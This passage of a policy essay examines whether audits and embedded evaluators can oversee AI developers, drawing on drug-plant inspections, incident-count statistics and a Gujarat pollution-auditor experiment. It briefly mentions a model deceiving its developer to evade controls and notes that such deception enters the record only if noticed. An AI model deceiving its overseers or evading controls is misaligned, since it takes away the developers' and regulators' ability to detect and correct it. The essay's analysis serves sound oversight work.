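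Some authorities have shown that they will act against a leading developer. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation of AI developers. Neither action is an inspection, and neither has yet shown what penalty a government would insist on. But California would lose a lot by harming its AI industry, so the lawsuit is some evidence that dependence doesn't always protect a developer.

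### Do controls stay the same between visits?

Drug plants seem to follow their routines less closely as time passes after an inspection, but they mostly keep making the same tablets in the same way. An AI developer's product and process both change quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. An inspector who returns after a year may find that the earlier results no longer apply and the earlier tests no longer work.

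Even a careful assessment can be out of date when it appears. METR's review of Anthropic's August report covered the models as of 15 July, and by the time METR published it almost four months later, Anthropic already had stronger ones. If a developer makes a major change to its training or safeguards every two months, an auditor who examines only the current arrangements once a year would see one version in six.

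Illinois partly allows for this. A developer must publish material changes to its framework within 30 days, and must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. But the developer writes these documents itself, and the auditor might not check them until the next annual visit.

Auditors could focus on how the developer handles change. The valsartan contamination began with a process change that the plant had not properly assessed. An AI auditor could ask who must approve a change to the safeguards, which tests staff must run first, and whether they ran them for the last 20 changes. These procedures will probably outlast any one model, so findings about them would stay useful for longer.

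Embedded evaluators also have the advantage of watching changes as they happen. They may lose this advantage if AI takes over more of the research. Rodriguez notes that each faster round of development leaves less time to verify a model before it helps to build the next one. For example, six evaluators who can follow 10 major changes a year may not be able to follow 40.

### Can anyone learn from the outcomes?

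Records of drug defects are flawed, but they cover hundreds of recalls a year across thousands of plants. There are only a few leading AI developers and few public records of their failures. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even if developers reported every incident, there would be too few cases to measure the effect of inspections.

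Suppose developers have an average of 1.0 serious incidents a year without inspection and 0.8 with it. The formula used earlier for a trial of drug inspections gives the amount of data each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the 5% significance level:

n = 7.85 × (1.0 + 0.8) / (1.0 − 0.8)² ≈ 353

The unit is a firm-year, meaning one company observed for one year. With ten companies split evenly into two groups, each group would add five firm-years a year, so the trial would take about 71 years. The table shows how this estimate changes with the number of incidents and the size of the effect.

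| Incidents per firm-year without inspection | With inspection | Firm-years needed per group | Duration with ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 353 | 71 years |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 47 | 9 years |
| 10 | 8 | 35 | 7 years |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | about 35,000 | about 7,000 years |

If each firm has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, nobody could learn from experience whether inspections reduce that risk. Smaller, more frequent incidents look like a more promising test, and California's claim of 80 at one company suggests that they occur. But even by an optimistic estimate, that test would take seven years, which is a long time in this industry.

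The formula assumes that incidents happen independently. If one faulty training run typically causes ten incidents at once, ten incidents a year provide no more information than one, and the trial again takes 71 years. With only five firms in each group, the most careful companies could also end up in the same group by chance. Inspected firms may also report more incidents because inspectors are looking for them, the same detection effect that distorts drug recalls.

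A firm that wants a good record could also classify fewer events as incidents, as a drug plant can with complaints. Illinois's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such an incident enters the record only if the developer notices the deception and judges it serious enough.

Researchers can study single incidents in depth instead of relying on counts. METR proposes examining transcripts of what the AI did, interviewing employees and looking for training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. This can show how a failure happened and what might have stopped it, which is useful even if it happened only once, but it can't show whether firms with inspectors have fewer failures.

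### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

FDA investigators work for the government, but Illinois's auditors will work for private firms that the developers hire. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on whether this matters, from an experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

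Certain plants in Gujarat had to have private auditors measure their pollution each year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the contract. For the experiment, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers checked some of the measurements by repeating them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

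Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of readings for airborne particles broke the legal limit, when the true share was about 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Unlike most studies of inspections, the experiment measured the plants' pollution as well as the auditors' reports.

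The AI schemes adopt little of this. Illinois has developers hire their own auditors. California's SB 813 lets the assessed company pay the verifier as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the Gujarat plants could get clean reports without bonuses because they could hire a different auditor the next year.

The voluntary arrangements vary. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, though Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is to act as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Even unpaid evaluators need access, and the developers choose who gets it. The Indian Express reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI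 were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Copying the Gujarat reform would be harder for AI. A second engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two competent teams may disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, pointed to specialist firms and the large accounting firms, but it is unclear how many of them could judge an AI training run. The experiment also changed how auditors were chosen, paid and supervised all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

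Central payment would still be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and a state agency could choose a qualified auditor that has no business with the developer being audited. Illinois requires audits only of developers with over $500 million in revenue, which could afford the fee, so the objection from startups that audits are too expensive for them doesn't apply there. The agency could also get repeat measurements by having a second team re-examine a few of the more factual findings, such as whether a test environment was cut off from the internet.
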